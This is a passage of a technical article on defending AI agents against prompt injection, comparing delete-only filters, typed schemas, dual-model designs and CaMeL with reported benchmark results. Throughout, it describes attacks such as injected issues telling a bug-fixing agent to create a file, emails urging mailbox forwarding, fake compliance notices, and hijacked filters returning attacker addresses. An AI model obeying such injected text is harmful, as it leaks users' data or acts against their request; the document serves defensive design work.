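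For an email of 8 paragraphs, 40 sentences and 600 words, the choice of segment looks like this:

| Segment | Possible outputs, at most | What deletion can do to an honest text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 2⁸ = 256 | Drop a whole topic |
| Sentence | 2⁴⁰ | Also attach "it" or "this" to the wrong thing |
| Word | 2⁶⁰⁰ | Also build new sentences or remove a "not" |
| Character | About 2³⁶⁰⁰ | Also build almost any short text |

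Larger segments can force the filter to discard more useful text. If an attacker places one sentence inside a long, useful paragraph, as someone might on a wiki page, the filter has to discard the whole paragraph or keep the injection. Sentences are a reasonable default for prose. List items are the natural segments in a list, and rows are the natural segments in a table, because a cell without its row can mislead badly. Code can also limit the number of gaps left by deletions, since each gap joins two segments that were not adjacent in the original.

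Filtering a whole JSON string with DataFilter sometimes produced invalid JSON, so its code parses the object, filters each key and value separately, and rebuilds the structure. A delete-only version can leave the keys unchanged and treat each value as a separate document.

### Who performs the edit in other published filters

PromptArmor has its model repeat the injected text, and code then deletes the closest match from the original. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* gives this description and reimplements PromptArmor because no released code was available. In that version, the model sometimes added explanations that interfered with the match, until the prompt was rewritten. Those explanations could not reach the main model, because code uses the reply only to locate text in the source. However, the deleted span can start and end anywhere, so PromptArmor can join half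 of one sentence to half of another.

The rebuilt PromptArmor, with GPT-4.1 as the detector and GPT-4o as the agent, let at most 2.5% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeed, but utility fell from 81.4% to 72.2%. A second reconstruction of PromptArmor, in *PISanitizer*, used GPT-4o on long research papers and reduced attack success only from 92% to 74%. *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptArmor as a detector followed by a rewriter, so a developer who adopts an implementation should check which component edits the text.

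PISanitizer decides which text to delete using a model's attention weights rather than its written answer. It gives Llama-3.1-8B the untrusted text, tells it to do whatever the text says, and stops it after one output token. Code then reads the attention weights, which measure how strongly each input token influenced that output. Tokens in an injected instruction that the model is likely to follow should have high weights. For each token, the code averages the weights within each layer and takes the highest average. It then smooths these scores along the text, merges nearby peaks into groups, and deletes the highest-scoring group if it exceeds a threshold. PISanitizer repeats this up to five times.

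So code performs the edit, and each round can remove only one unbroken run of tokens. After five rounds, the main model receives at most six pieces of the original. This limit is useful, but three pieces of the message about the signed contract were enough to form a command.

*PISanitizer* reports attack success of 2% or less with seven main models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, against an attack that combines several standard tricks. With GPT-4.1 completing code, the filter reduced the rate from 73% to zero. On average, the filter removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed belonged to the injection. The injected text it left behind usually no longer worked. For two of the four kinds of injected task, including the default one, the test counts an attack as successful only if the main model's output begins with the attacker's text.

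Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) criticise that kind of measure in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, because a model may answer the user first and obey the attacker afterwards. Their filter, SONAR, is the closest published match to deletion by number. Code splits the text into sentences. A small classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares each sentence with the user's instruction. Sentences that contradict the instruction unusually strongly for that text become "seeds", as do sentences that look like commands. Code removes the seeds and their suspicious neighbours, then joins the remaining sentences in their original order.

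The classifier outputs only scores, so SONAR can't add anything except the joins between whole sentences. Datta and colleagues tested it with five open models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Llama 3 8B, the four standard attacks on the AlpacaFarm data succeeded in at most 1.9% of cases. On BIPIA, a harder benchmark, 15% of attacks still succeeded in the computer-code task.

SONAR always marks at least one sentence for removal, even in a harmless text. If it marks every sentence, it keeps the least suspicious one. On clean inputs this lowered the score by only about four percentage points, but those inputs averaged 2.2 sentences, so SONAR was deleting close to half of a typical text. Datta and colleagues score whether the model still attempts the right task, and deliberately leave aside whether its answer is correct. A model given a contract with a missing sentence could therefore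 score well and still give a wrong answer about the notice period.

SONAR and PISanitizer both worked less well when they deleted text in smaller pieces. When SONAR deleted only the seeds and left their neighbours, attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions succeeded in 25.5% of cases instead of 1.4%. When PISanitizer judged each token separately, it allowed 16% of attacks at one threshold, compared with 1% when it judged tokens in groups. A stricter threshold reduced utility instead. This is a second reason to avoid very small segments, since what remains of a partly deleted injection can still work.

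Soft Instruction De-escalation gives the editing back to a model. Walter and colleagues append a dummy instruction, "I instruct you to clean the windows", to the untrusted text and ask a model to neutralise every instruction it finds. If the dummy survives word for word, code halts the agent, on the assumption that an injection has told the model to leave the text alone. Otherwise, another model call looks for remaining instructions. The dummy is a good test for a filter that has stopped working, but it doesn't limit what the filter can write. A hijacked filter can delete the dummy and add an instruction to make a bank transfer.

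This defence reduced the success rate of standard attacks on AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites to zero with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. In a comparison using GPT-4o without an attack, the defended agent's utility was 55.7%, while an agent protected by PromptGuard, a classifier that let through 26% of one attack, reached 79.4%. The loss therefore looks larger than the "minor" degradation that Walter and colleagues describe.

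They also compared three ways to neutralise an instruction: masking it with a placeholder, deleting it, and rephrasing it as information. All three stopped the attacks, but masking gave the best utility under attack and rephrasing the worst. For example, rephrasing "Please pay the amount" as "Payment can be made" could make an agent fail a legitimate task. This suggests that a developer would lose little by giving up rephrasing. Trusted code can do the masking from a list of numbers.

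The last system has no filter model. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses fixed rules to find forged conversation turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. Code then removes the matching text or replaces it with a fixed placeholder. An attacker has no model to hijack at this stage, and the only text the filter can add is the placeholder.

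SPILLWAY recorded no successful attacks in 2,847 attacked tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models. But the deletion rules contributed little to this result. With the smallest of the three models, a separate check on where each action sends things was enough by itself to reduce successful attacks to zero. The rules mainly helped the agent complete the user's task, raising utility under attack by about 10 percentage points on Slack and Travel. One rule looks for the exact wrapper that the benchmark puts around its injections, which a real attacker would have no reason to use.

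*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) tests rules without such an action check in a different setting. Models answered questions about documents to create training data, and some of the documents contained instruction-like passages. Deleting passages that matched a list of keywords and patterns reduced the rate at which the model obeyed such passages from 88% to 13%, and kept nearly all of the clean text. That is a large reduction for a few lines of ordinary code, but anyone who reads the list can word instructions to avoid matching it.

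### Characters, boundaries and placeholders

Code has to normalize the text before splitting it into segments. An email can contain invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and the Unicode "tag" characters, which correspond to ordinary letters. Some models can read words written in tag characters, and an invisible character inside an ordinary word may cause other models to process it as unusual tokens. If the filter and the main model treat such characters differently, the filter may approve a segment that means something else to the main model.

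Trusted code should remove invisible characters first, then split the cleaned text, show it to the filter and rebuild the output from that same version. Cleaning only the filter's copy would do harm, because the filter would judge a different text from the one the main model receives. The standard Unicode normalisation forms are not enough on their own. NFKC turns unusual letter shapes into ordinary ones but leaves zero-width spaces in place. It also turns 10² into 102, which could change the meaning of a contract. It is safer to use NFC, a milder form, with an explicit list of characters to delete. The list needs care because Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible joining characters legitimately.

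Segment boundaries can also fall in the wrong place in non-malicious text. A naive splitter cuts after every full stop, so it divides "Please hold payment no. 12 until Friday and release payment no. 13 today." into three pieces. If the filter deletes the middle piece, the main model reads "Please hold payment no. 13 today." Datta and colleagues use the language-processing library spaCy partly because it handles abbreviations, web addresses and decimals. As a further safeguard, code can merge any very short segment with its neighbour.

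An attacker can also exploit the splitter. A web page with public comments mixes text from several people, and an opening quotation mark or code marker in one comment might cause a poorly written splitter to put the next comment in the same segment. Code should split by author or page element first and only then into sentences. Each segment should also keep its trailing spaces and line breaks so that joining the segments reproduces the source exactly, which is easy to test automatically on every document.

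If code leaves a placeholder such as "[text removed]" where it deletes something, the main model is less likely to read "it" as referring to the wrong invoice. The result is no longer strictly a subsequence of the original, but the only addition is a string that the developer wrote. The filter must not choose the wording, because a placeholder that lets it add a reason, such as "removed: duplicate of the request the user approved", is a free-text field. Attackers can also type the placeholder into their own emails, so the main model's instructions shouldn't give it any authority. Walter and colleagues remove their placeholders before the agent reads the text, so their good results for masking are not evidence for leaving placeholders in.

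### When the filter keeps the injection

The filter can always remove nothing, so the original text *x* is itself one of the possible outputs. If *s*(*y*) is again the probability that the main model carries out the attacker's goal after reading *y*, then

max { *s*(*y*) : *y* ∈ *P*(*x*) } ≥ *s*(*x*).

In the worst case, a delete-only filter is no better than having no filter, because any injection it leaves in place reaches the main model in the attacker's exact words. It could be slightly worse if the filter removes surrounding text that would have helped the main model recognize the injection. The design does guarantee that the filter can't add text of its own. The Sanitizer described earlier decoded a hidden instruction into plain English, and the Minimizer invented four hotel names. Neither could happen if code copied whole sentences from the source.

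How often an injection survives depends on the filter's judgement, and attackers can work on that.

| Filter | Who performs the edit | What the edit could add | Highest attack success reported for an attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | The filter model | Any text | 83% |
| PromptArmor, rebuilt | Code, by approximate matching | Sentences joined from separate pieces | 93% |
| PISanitizer | Code | Sentences joined from up to six pieces | 4% |
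| SONAR | Code | Joins between whole sentences | 2.4% |
| Soft Instruction De-escalation | A model | Any text | 15% |
| SPILLWAY | Code | Fixed placeholders | Not tested; 1.4% for attacks optimised against another defence |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. DataFilter, PromptArmor and Soft Instruction De-escalation were tested against an automated search in which a strong language model, with full knowledge of the defence, kept revising each attack. PISanitizer and SONAR were tested against attacks designed by their own developers. The main attack on SONAR lowered only one of the scores the filter uses, and Datta and colleagues attribute its failure to the other signals, which were unaffected. An attacker would presumably target those too. The tests also used different tasks and main models. Without any defence, the automated search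 succeeded in 100% of cases in DataFilter's test but 75% in Walter and colleagues' test.

The attacks that got through tended not to sound like commands. Some that got past DataFilter were presented as a necessary step of the user's task. Those that got past Soft Instruction De-escalation included a fake performance benchmark containing a ready-made tool call, a "mandatory compliance" notice, and a message saying that a page had failed to load and a copy was available at another address. A filter that deleted all such text would also delete real error messages and company policies.

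The developer therefore has to assume that some injections will reach the main model unchanged when deciding what that model may do. For the contract question, the main model needs to read a range of sentences and answer the user, so trusted code can withhold the tools for sending mail and opening links until the model has finished.

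## Allowing the filter only to fill in a fixed schema

A delete-only filter passes on the attacker's exact words whenever it fails to remove them. A schema keeps those words out because the filter only fills in fields defined by the developer and passes on none of the original text. For the email assistant, the fields might record whether a message needs an answer, what it is about and how soon the answer is due. Trusted code checks the completed fields before the main model receives them.

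### Four types of value

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a general method in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The term "privilege separation" comes from operating systems, where one process holds sensitive powers and the processes that deal with outsiders can reach it only through a narrow interface. Here, a "quarantined" model (the filter) reads the untrusted text, and a "privileged" model (the main model) acts.

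The filter can send the main model only integers, floating-point numbers (which can have a fractional part), Booleans (true or false) and enums (values from a list the developer writes in advance). It can return several values together. The main model can send anything to the filter.

Jacob and colleagues argue that a fixed schema stops prompt injection because an instruction needs freeform text, which none of the four types allows. This is clearly true for Booleans and enums. For numbers, it depends on the permitted range, since a long enough integer can encode a sentence.

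The method is meant for tasks in which the main model has to make a decision based on the untrusted text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call these tasks data dependent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A task is data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains, and data dependent otherwise. Saving an attachment to a folder is data independent, so the main model doesn't have to know what the attachment says. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do app is data dependent, because the main model must learn something about the list before it can choose its next tool call.

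In FIDES, an agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the main model handles data-dependent tasks by querying a filter whose replies must match a schema. FIDES also records each value's type in a security label, so a policy can treat a Boolean from an untrusted email differently from a string. With policy checks turned off, every agent design the researchers tested on AgentDojo, including FIDES, allowed practical injections.

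### Three designs and their results

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a version with typed fields.

| Agent and model | What the filter may return | Attack success, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two integers for each review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
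| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | A file number and line numbers | 94.3% → 0% | 49.7% → 14.6% |

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and is tested on 500 requests. WebShop has no product reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. The attacker controls one review of the product the user wants, and ends it by claiming in capital letters that the product is a federally banned substance and ordering the agent to go back and buy something else. In the defended version, the filter reads each review and returns two integers, one from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The difference in utility is three requests out of 500, so the typed fields caused no measurable loss of utility here.

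The fields replace only the reviews, so the main model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description. That is fine if the store writes the descriptions, but on a marketplace the sellers write them, and a hostile seller could put the same block of capitals there. A developer would have to give the description its own fields or treat it as a separate write point.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The test has 100 pairs of simulated people, and every entry in the user's calendar contains a secret code. A malicious correspondent replies to the invitation by asking for the whole week's calendar data, and the attack succeeds if the code appears in any email the agent sends. In the defended version, the filter reads the email thread and returns the proposed times, each from a fixed list of hourly slots. The main model compares these times with the calendar, and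 a third model writes the reply from the user's original instruction and the main model's list of times. Neither of these two models reads the correspondent's emails.

A field for a time slot can't hold the meeting's topic or video link. The filter stores this text in an opaque variable, which the main model can pass on but not read, and code inserts it into the new calendar entry. But the main model has access to the calendar, so if it reads event descriptions when the user schedules the next meeting, it will read any injection in this meeting's description. The test could not have detected this because it used each person in only one pair. The developer can prevent it by giving the main model a list of free and busy hours without descriptions, which is enough to find a time and also keeps the secrets out of its context.

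### Why the bug fixer lost so much

The third agent repairs bugs that users have reported on GitHub. The researchers used the 247 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues with tests for the correct solution. The attacker adds a few sentences to the issue, telling the agent not to fix the bug and to create a file called `pipipi.py` instead. The undefended agent nearly always did so.

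In the defended version, the filter reads the issue and has a read-only copy of the repository. It returns the faulty file's position in a sorted list of the repository's files and the line numbers of the faulty code. The main model, which never sees the issue, looks up the file, edits the code near those lines, runs the project's tests and submits a patch.

The number of correct repairs fell from about 123 to 36. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the missing description, which is plausible because the main model is given the bug's location but not what is wrong. If the faulty line is in a date parser, for example, the code may look reasonable to someone who hasn't read that 29 February should be valid. The project's existing tests probably don't help much, since users would seldom need to report a bug that the tests caught.

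The comparison may also exaggerate the loss. From the paper's description, the defended runs seem to have had the injection in the issue, while the undefended utility comes from runs without one. If so, some of the failures may have come from a hijacked filter returning the wrong lines.

A form with more fields might recover some of these repairs. The paper's introduction mentions the type of bug as something the filter could pass on, but the tested version had no field for it. The developer could add an enum with values such as "wrong boundary", "wrong exception" and "missing check for an empty value", and another for the kind of behaviour the user expected. The paper has no results for richer forms and leaves improving utility to future work.

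GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are also much less capable than the models available in late 2026. A current model may be better at inferring a fault from the surrounding code and less likely to obey a crude injection even when it has no defence. The 0% results should hold for other models because the filter has no field in which to write an instruction.

The schema's protections apply only to the text that the typed fields replaced. The bug fixer's main model still reads the repository, including its comments, documentation and file names, which can contain text from anyone whose contribution the maintainers have accepted. It also reads whatever the tests print. The main model has no hard limit on which lines it edits, because the window around the reported lines is only guidance in its prompt. A developer who needs that limit has to write code that checks the patch.

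### Writing the form

A schema for the email assistant might look like this in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "needs_reply": {"type": "boolean"},
    "topic": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["invoice", "contract", "meeting", "delivery", "other"]},
    "days_left": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "minimum": 0, "maximum": 90}
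  },
  "required": ["needs_reply", "topic", "days_left"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

**Numeric fields need a minimum and a maximum.** If `days_left` could be any integer, a hijacked filter could return one with 200 digits, which is enough to encode more than 80 characters of text. The text could do harm only if the main model decoded it, which it probably wouldn't, but no legitimate deadline needs 200 digits. Floating-point numbers also need a fixed number of decimal places. An integer, such as a price in cents, is often simpler.

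**The developer has to write the enum values.** If code builds an enum while the program runs, for example from the subject lines in a mailbox, one of the values can be an injection written by a sender, even though the enum still looks like a list of fixed choices. If the filter has to pick an item from a list that outsiders can edit, it should return the item's position. Code can then use it to open the message or file without showing the name to the main model.

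**Every question needs an option for when there is no answer.** OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values as a result. If "other" and null are allowed values, the filter doesn't have to invent a deadline for an email that mentions none.

No field should hold free text. Developers are often tempted to add a string called `notes` or `reason` for whatever the schema doesn't cover, but an attacker can put instructions there. Restricting the string to a format such as "email address" doesn't help enough, because the part before the @ can spell out a short command with dots between the words. If the main model must identify which supplier sent an invoice, the filter can return the supplier's position in the user's own list. If the main model only has to pass the text along, an opaque variable can stand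 in for it.

A filter that can add extra fields to its output can also write free text in their names. Setting `additionalProperties` to false prevents this. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* suggests using a list of key-value pairs, with both as strings, when developers don't know the field names in advance. That is convenient for extracting data, but it lets the filter write anything.

**Lists need a maximum length.** Jacob and colleagues cap their lists to prevent the filter from encoding a message for the main model. The calendar test has 63 hourly slots a week if the last one each day ends at five. Even if code sorts the list and removes repeats, the filter can return any of 2⁶³ combinations. A limit of three slots reduces that to 41,728. Two line numbers would be enough to define the bug fixer's window, which runs from a little before the lowest line to a little after the highest.

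Trusted code should write the text that the main model reads. After checking the filter's reply, the code can use its own template to print "Message 7: needs a reply, topic invoice, due in 12 days". The developer then chooses the field names, units and enum spellings, and the error text if a check fails. Pasting the filter's JSON into the context is riskier, because the main model may interpret it differently from the program that checked it.

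The developer should also decide who writes the questions. If the main model can write a new yes-or-no question for each email, the meaning of each answer depends on the question. A "yes" to "Has the finance director approved this payment?" is much more useful to an attacker than a "yes" to "Does this message need a reply?"

### What OpenAI recommends between agents

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* similarly advises developers who connect several models in a workflow to use structured outputs between steps, with enums, fixed schemas and required field names, to remove free-text channels that attackers could use. It also recommends extracting only specific fields from outside text and keeping untrusted values out of developer messages, which take precedence over user messages. A completed form should therefore go into a user message, even after it has passed every check.

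OpenAI adds that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it. One reason is that a fixed schema can still include a string field, which can hold any text. The first example in OpenAI's guide to structured outputs extracts an event's name, date and participants, all as strings. Anthropic's first example has three strings and a Boolean. These schemas are sensible for filling a database, but a developer who uses one as a security boundary barely limits what the filter can insert.

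### What structured-output modes guarantee

A filter model may not follow a schema that is only given in its prompt. Model suppliers now offer structured outputs, in which the software that runs the model enforces the schema as the model writes.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how this works. The supplier converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. With constrained decoding, the software checks after each token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, the model can write an opening brace at the start of a reply but not halfway through a field name. In the `topic` field above, it can only write tokens that continue one of the five permitted words.

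On OpenAI's test of following complicated schemas, GPT-4o scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. JSON mode, an older feature, guarantees that the reply is valid JSON but doesn't restrict which fields it contains.

The guarantee has exceptions, and one can let free text through. The model can refuse a request for safety reasons. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field outside the schema, and Anthropic warns that the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. A hijacked filter might be able to write a refusal that contains the attacker's words, and an error handler that forwards the refusal to the main model would then defeat the purpose of the schema. A reply can also be cut off at its maximum length, which leaves it incomplete, but the part that was written still follows the grammar.

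Suppliers enforce different parts of a schema. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values and limits on list length, though not for fine-tuned models. Anthropic doesn't enforce numerical ranges, string lengths or maximum list lengths on its servers. Before sending the schema, most of its client libraries move these limits into the field descriptions. Some helpers then check the reply against the original schema, but developers who don't use one get no range check. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so code should ignore case when comparing them and print each value as the developer wrote it.

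OpenAI allows at most 1,000 enum values in a schema, so an enum can't list every file name in a repository with 2,000 files. This is another reason to use a number instead of a name.

Constrained decoding depends on the supplier being honest and its servers working correctly, so the developer's own code should check every reply against the schema again. That second check is what enforces the limit on what the filter can insert. Constrained decoding is still useful because it makes failed checks rare.

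Neither the grammar nor the check verifies that a value is true. If an email says that the invoice is due on Friday and the filter returns 60 days, the form is still valid. OpenAI lists mistakes inside the values as a limitation of the feature. A typed verdict can also be wrong. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested small models as security checks that choose between fixed options and found many wrong decisions, while an ordinary rule applied to typed facts was right every time on all six of their test policies.

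It seems better to ask the filter factual questions and let code make the simple decisions. A schema for invoices could hold the amount in cents and the supplier's position in the user's list of suppliers, and code could compare both with the purchase order. A single field called `safe_to_pay` would hide those facts and leave the decision to the filter, which is the model an attacker can reach most easily.

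### Capacity in bits

A developer can compare two schemas by counting their possible outputs. The capacity of a form is

*C*(*x*) = log₂ |*P*(*x*)| bits,

where |*P*(*x*)| is the number of possible outputs for the text *x*. Each additional bit doubles the number of different messages that the filter can send. For independent fields, the numbers of values multiply and the bits add.

| What the filter may return | Possible outputs | Capacity in bits |
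|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Two scores from 1 to 5 | 25 | 4.6 |
| The email form above | 2 × 5 × 92 = 920 | 9.8 |
| A file among 2,000 and a line among 500 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| An integer with up to 200 digits | About 10²⁰⁰ | 664 |
| A string of 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |

The email form can carry less information than two printable characters. Adding one 200-character `notes` field would multiply its capacity by more than 130, so the limits on the other fields would hardly matter.

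Capacity is useful for finding fields that can carry much more information than their purpose requires. It doesn't measure harm, since a single incorrect Boolean can approve a payment. It also can't be used to compare a schema with a delete-only filter, because the attacker writes the sentences that a delete-only filter keeps.

### Repeated calls add up

One form can carry little information, but an agent may read thousands of them, and *n* forms of *C* bits each can carry *nC* bits. With two scores from 1 to 5 in each review, 283 reviews can carry as much information as the 200-character string. An attacker who controls that many reviews could in principle encode a sentence in the scores. However, nothing would prompt the main model to read the scores as text, and the form has no field that could hold an instruction to do so.

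Follow-up questions are a more realistic concern. Suppose the main model is looking for the cause of a failed delivery and sends the filter 20 yes-or-no questions about a supplier's report, choosing each one based on the last answer. A hijacked filter can use its answers to steer the main model down any of 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. At one bit per answer, the 20 answers can carry as much information as the bug fixer's file and line.

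Trusted code can set a budget, such as three questions per document and 50 forms per task, and stop when the main model reaches it. Failed attempts should count toward the budget. If the filter can retry after an invalid reply, the main model shouldn't learn how many attempts it took, because the filter can control that number too.

A better solution is to combine the forms before the main model reads them. The main model can receive one average for each of the two scores instead of hundreds of pairs of scores. If code rounds each average to a whole number from 1 to 5, the main model gets 4.6 bits, however many reviews the attacker writes.

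### How the median limits an attacker

The invoice agent that receives a yes or no for each file follows what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the "map-reduce" pattern. They recommend combining the results either without a language model, using a method that tolerates tampering with individual inputs, or with a language model, but only after code has checked that the results can't contain an injection, for example by confirming that each one is a number.

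The median, the middle value when code sorts the scores, tolerates tampering well. Suppose a product has nine reviews, four of them written by an attacker. The median is the fifth score. If the attacker's scores are all lower than the honest ones, they fill the first four positions and the median is the lowest honest score. If they are all higher, the median is the highest honest score. Any other four scores also leave the median within the range of the honest scores.

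With five hostile reviews, the guarantee no longer holds. If all five give a score of 1, the median is 1, even if every honest reviewer gave a 5. For any odd number of reviews *n*, the median stays within the honest range as long as the attacker controls at most (*n* − 1)/2 of them.

Suppose the five honest scores are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the attacker adds four 1s. The median falls from 4 to 3, which is still a score an honest reviewer gave. The mean falls from 4.2 to about 2.8, below any honest score. The attacker can still move the median, but only within the range of the honest scores, which gives no protection if those scores already run from 1 to 5.

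The protection a median gives also depends on how the system collects and reads the reviews. Code has to call the filter separately for each review, because otherwise a single injection could change all nine scores. Code also has to choose which reviews count, perhaps by accepting one per verified purchase, since five fake accounts can outvote four real customers. If someone has tampered with the filter model itself, they control all nine scores, so a median over calls to that model gives no protection.

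## Passing values by reference so the main model never reads them

An opaque variable reveals nothing about an email's content to the main model, whereas a completed form always reveals something, even if only that the email needs a reply. If the user wants to send the accounts department a summary of a supplier's email, trusted code can store the summary under a name, and the main model only has to specify where to send it.

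### The dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged main model calls the tools, and a quarantined filter with no tools reads the untrusted text, as in Jacob and colleagues' later agents. A "controller", ordinary trusted code, runs the tools, stores the results and inserts the values where they are needed.

Here is how the email assistant would summarise the supplier's latest email and send the summary to accounts:

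| Step | Main model's context | Filter's context | Stored by trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request and the list of tools | Nothing | Nothing |
| The main model asks for the email | Also "`$VAR1` is ready" | Nothing | `$VAR1`, the email |
| The main model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` | Also its own call, with the name `$VAR1` in it | "Summarise this", then the full email | `$VAR1` |
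| The filter replies | Also "`$VAR2` is ready" | The email and the summary | `$VAR1` and `$VAR2`, the summary |
| The main model sends `$VAR2` to accounts | Also "message sent" | Nothing, since the call is over | `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` |

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The filter may obey, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and anything it writes goes into `$VAR2`. The main model reads the same line as it would for an honest email. In the notation used earlier,

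*P*(*x*) = { "`$VAR2` is ready" }

for every email *x*. With one possible output, the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If code also reports failed calls, there are two possible outputs and a hijacked filter can choose between them, which makes one bit.

This only works if the filter can't choose the variable names and the tools' replies don't include the filter's text. A mail tool that confirms a message by quoting it would put the summary into the main model's context. Willison lets the main model see the filter's output only when code has checked that it is a category from a fixed list.

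Trusted code can also display `$VAR2` to the user. The text may contain a link or an image whose address includes private data, and loading the image sends that data to the attacker. Willison therefore wants code to allow only links and images from an approved list. He also imagines a summary that tells the user to paste a block of encoded text into a website, which an approved list would not prevent. Pasting text into the chat is also dangerous, because the main model treats it as the user's own words.

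Trusted code should record in the main model's chat history that it displayed `$VAR2`, but not the displayed text. Otherwise, the main model will read the summary on the next turn. If the user asks a follow-up question about the email, the main model can send the question to the filter along with `$VAR1`.

### A hijacked filter can still supply the wrong address

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that researchers led by Google DeepMind pointed out in his design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The main model correctly plans to fetch the notes, have the filter extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But someone who can edit the notes can make the filter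 return a different address. The main model then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

The filter could instead return the name of a more sensitive document. In the accounts example, the user chose the recipient, but the summary could still include a claim that the supplier has a new bank account. The pattern protects the main model from the text in a variable, but not the person or other email assistant who reads it later.

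Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual LLM pattern among six designs that make an agent less general but more resistant to injection. The invoice agent described earlier is an example of their map-reduce pattern, which is a special case of the dual LLM pattern. Two of the other designs have little to do with a filter's output. The action-selector pattern has a model choose from predefined actions and never shows it the results, and context minimisation removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer.

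The remaining two settle the agent's actions before any model reads untrusted text. In plan-then-execute, the main model lists its tool calls in advance. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the list contains one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, though it can change the email's body. Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program that can also call filters, and it has the same weakness.

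### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the main example of code-then-execute. Its main model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. Suppose the user says, "The supplier's latest email names a new contact. Ask them to confirm Thursday's meeting." The program might be:

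```
message = latest_email(sender="supplier")
contact = ask_filter("What is the new contact's address?",
                     message, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=contact, body="Could you confirm Thursday's meeting?")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. `message` came from an outsider, so `contact`, which the filter derived from it, is untrusted too. The return type guarantees only that `contact` has the form of an address.

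Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for `send_email` might allow recipients that the user typed or already has as contacts, and require the user's approval for any others. A hijacked filter can still return the attacker's address, but the message no longer goes out automatically.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules for combining tags. If a program or model derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

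readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

They consider two policies enough for most practical cases. One allows an action only if the decision to take it, and any argument that matters, came from trusted data. The other allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The second policy protects secrets but doesn't check facts, so it would let the summary with the false bank account go to the accounts department.

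CaMeL's division of labour can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the filter can be a small model on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the main model then never receives the user's mail.

### What a machine-checked analysis found

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses dual LLM agents using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same policy checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The comparison is used to determine what an injection reveals beyond what the task would have revealed anyway.

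If an attacker sends the same content in two runs with different private user data and observes something different, the agent has leaked the difference in the data. The agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent can also leak every difference it leaks, possibly in response to another message. For example, an assistant with permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting is still relatively secure if an injection makes it send the calendar, but not if the injection makes it send a password reset code.

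Dongol's first dual LLM agent has no tags. Its plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, passes both to the filter to write a reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. Separating the two models stops a hijacked filter from adding a tool call, but the filter can still quote the private notes in the reply that the plan already sends.

The second agent has tags, so the interpreter marks the filter's reply private because it derives from the notes, and the policy check blocks it from being sent. Dongol proves that this agent is secure no matter how the filter behaves, but the check also blocks every honest reply.

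This loss seems avoidable, because the honest reply in the example depends only on the email. If the plan left the notes out of the filter's call, the reply wouldn't carry the private tag and would pass the check. Developers should instruct the main model to give the filter only what each question needs. They can also have code warn them when a plan puts private data and an outsider's text in the same call.

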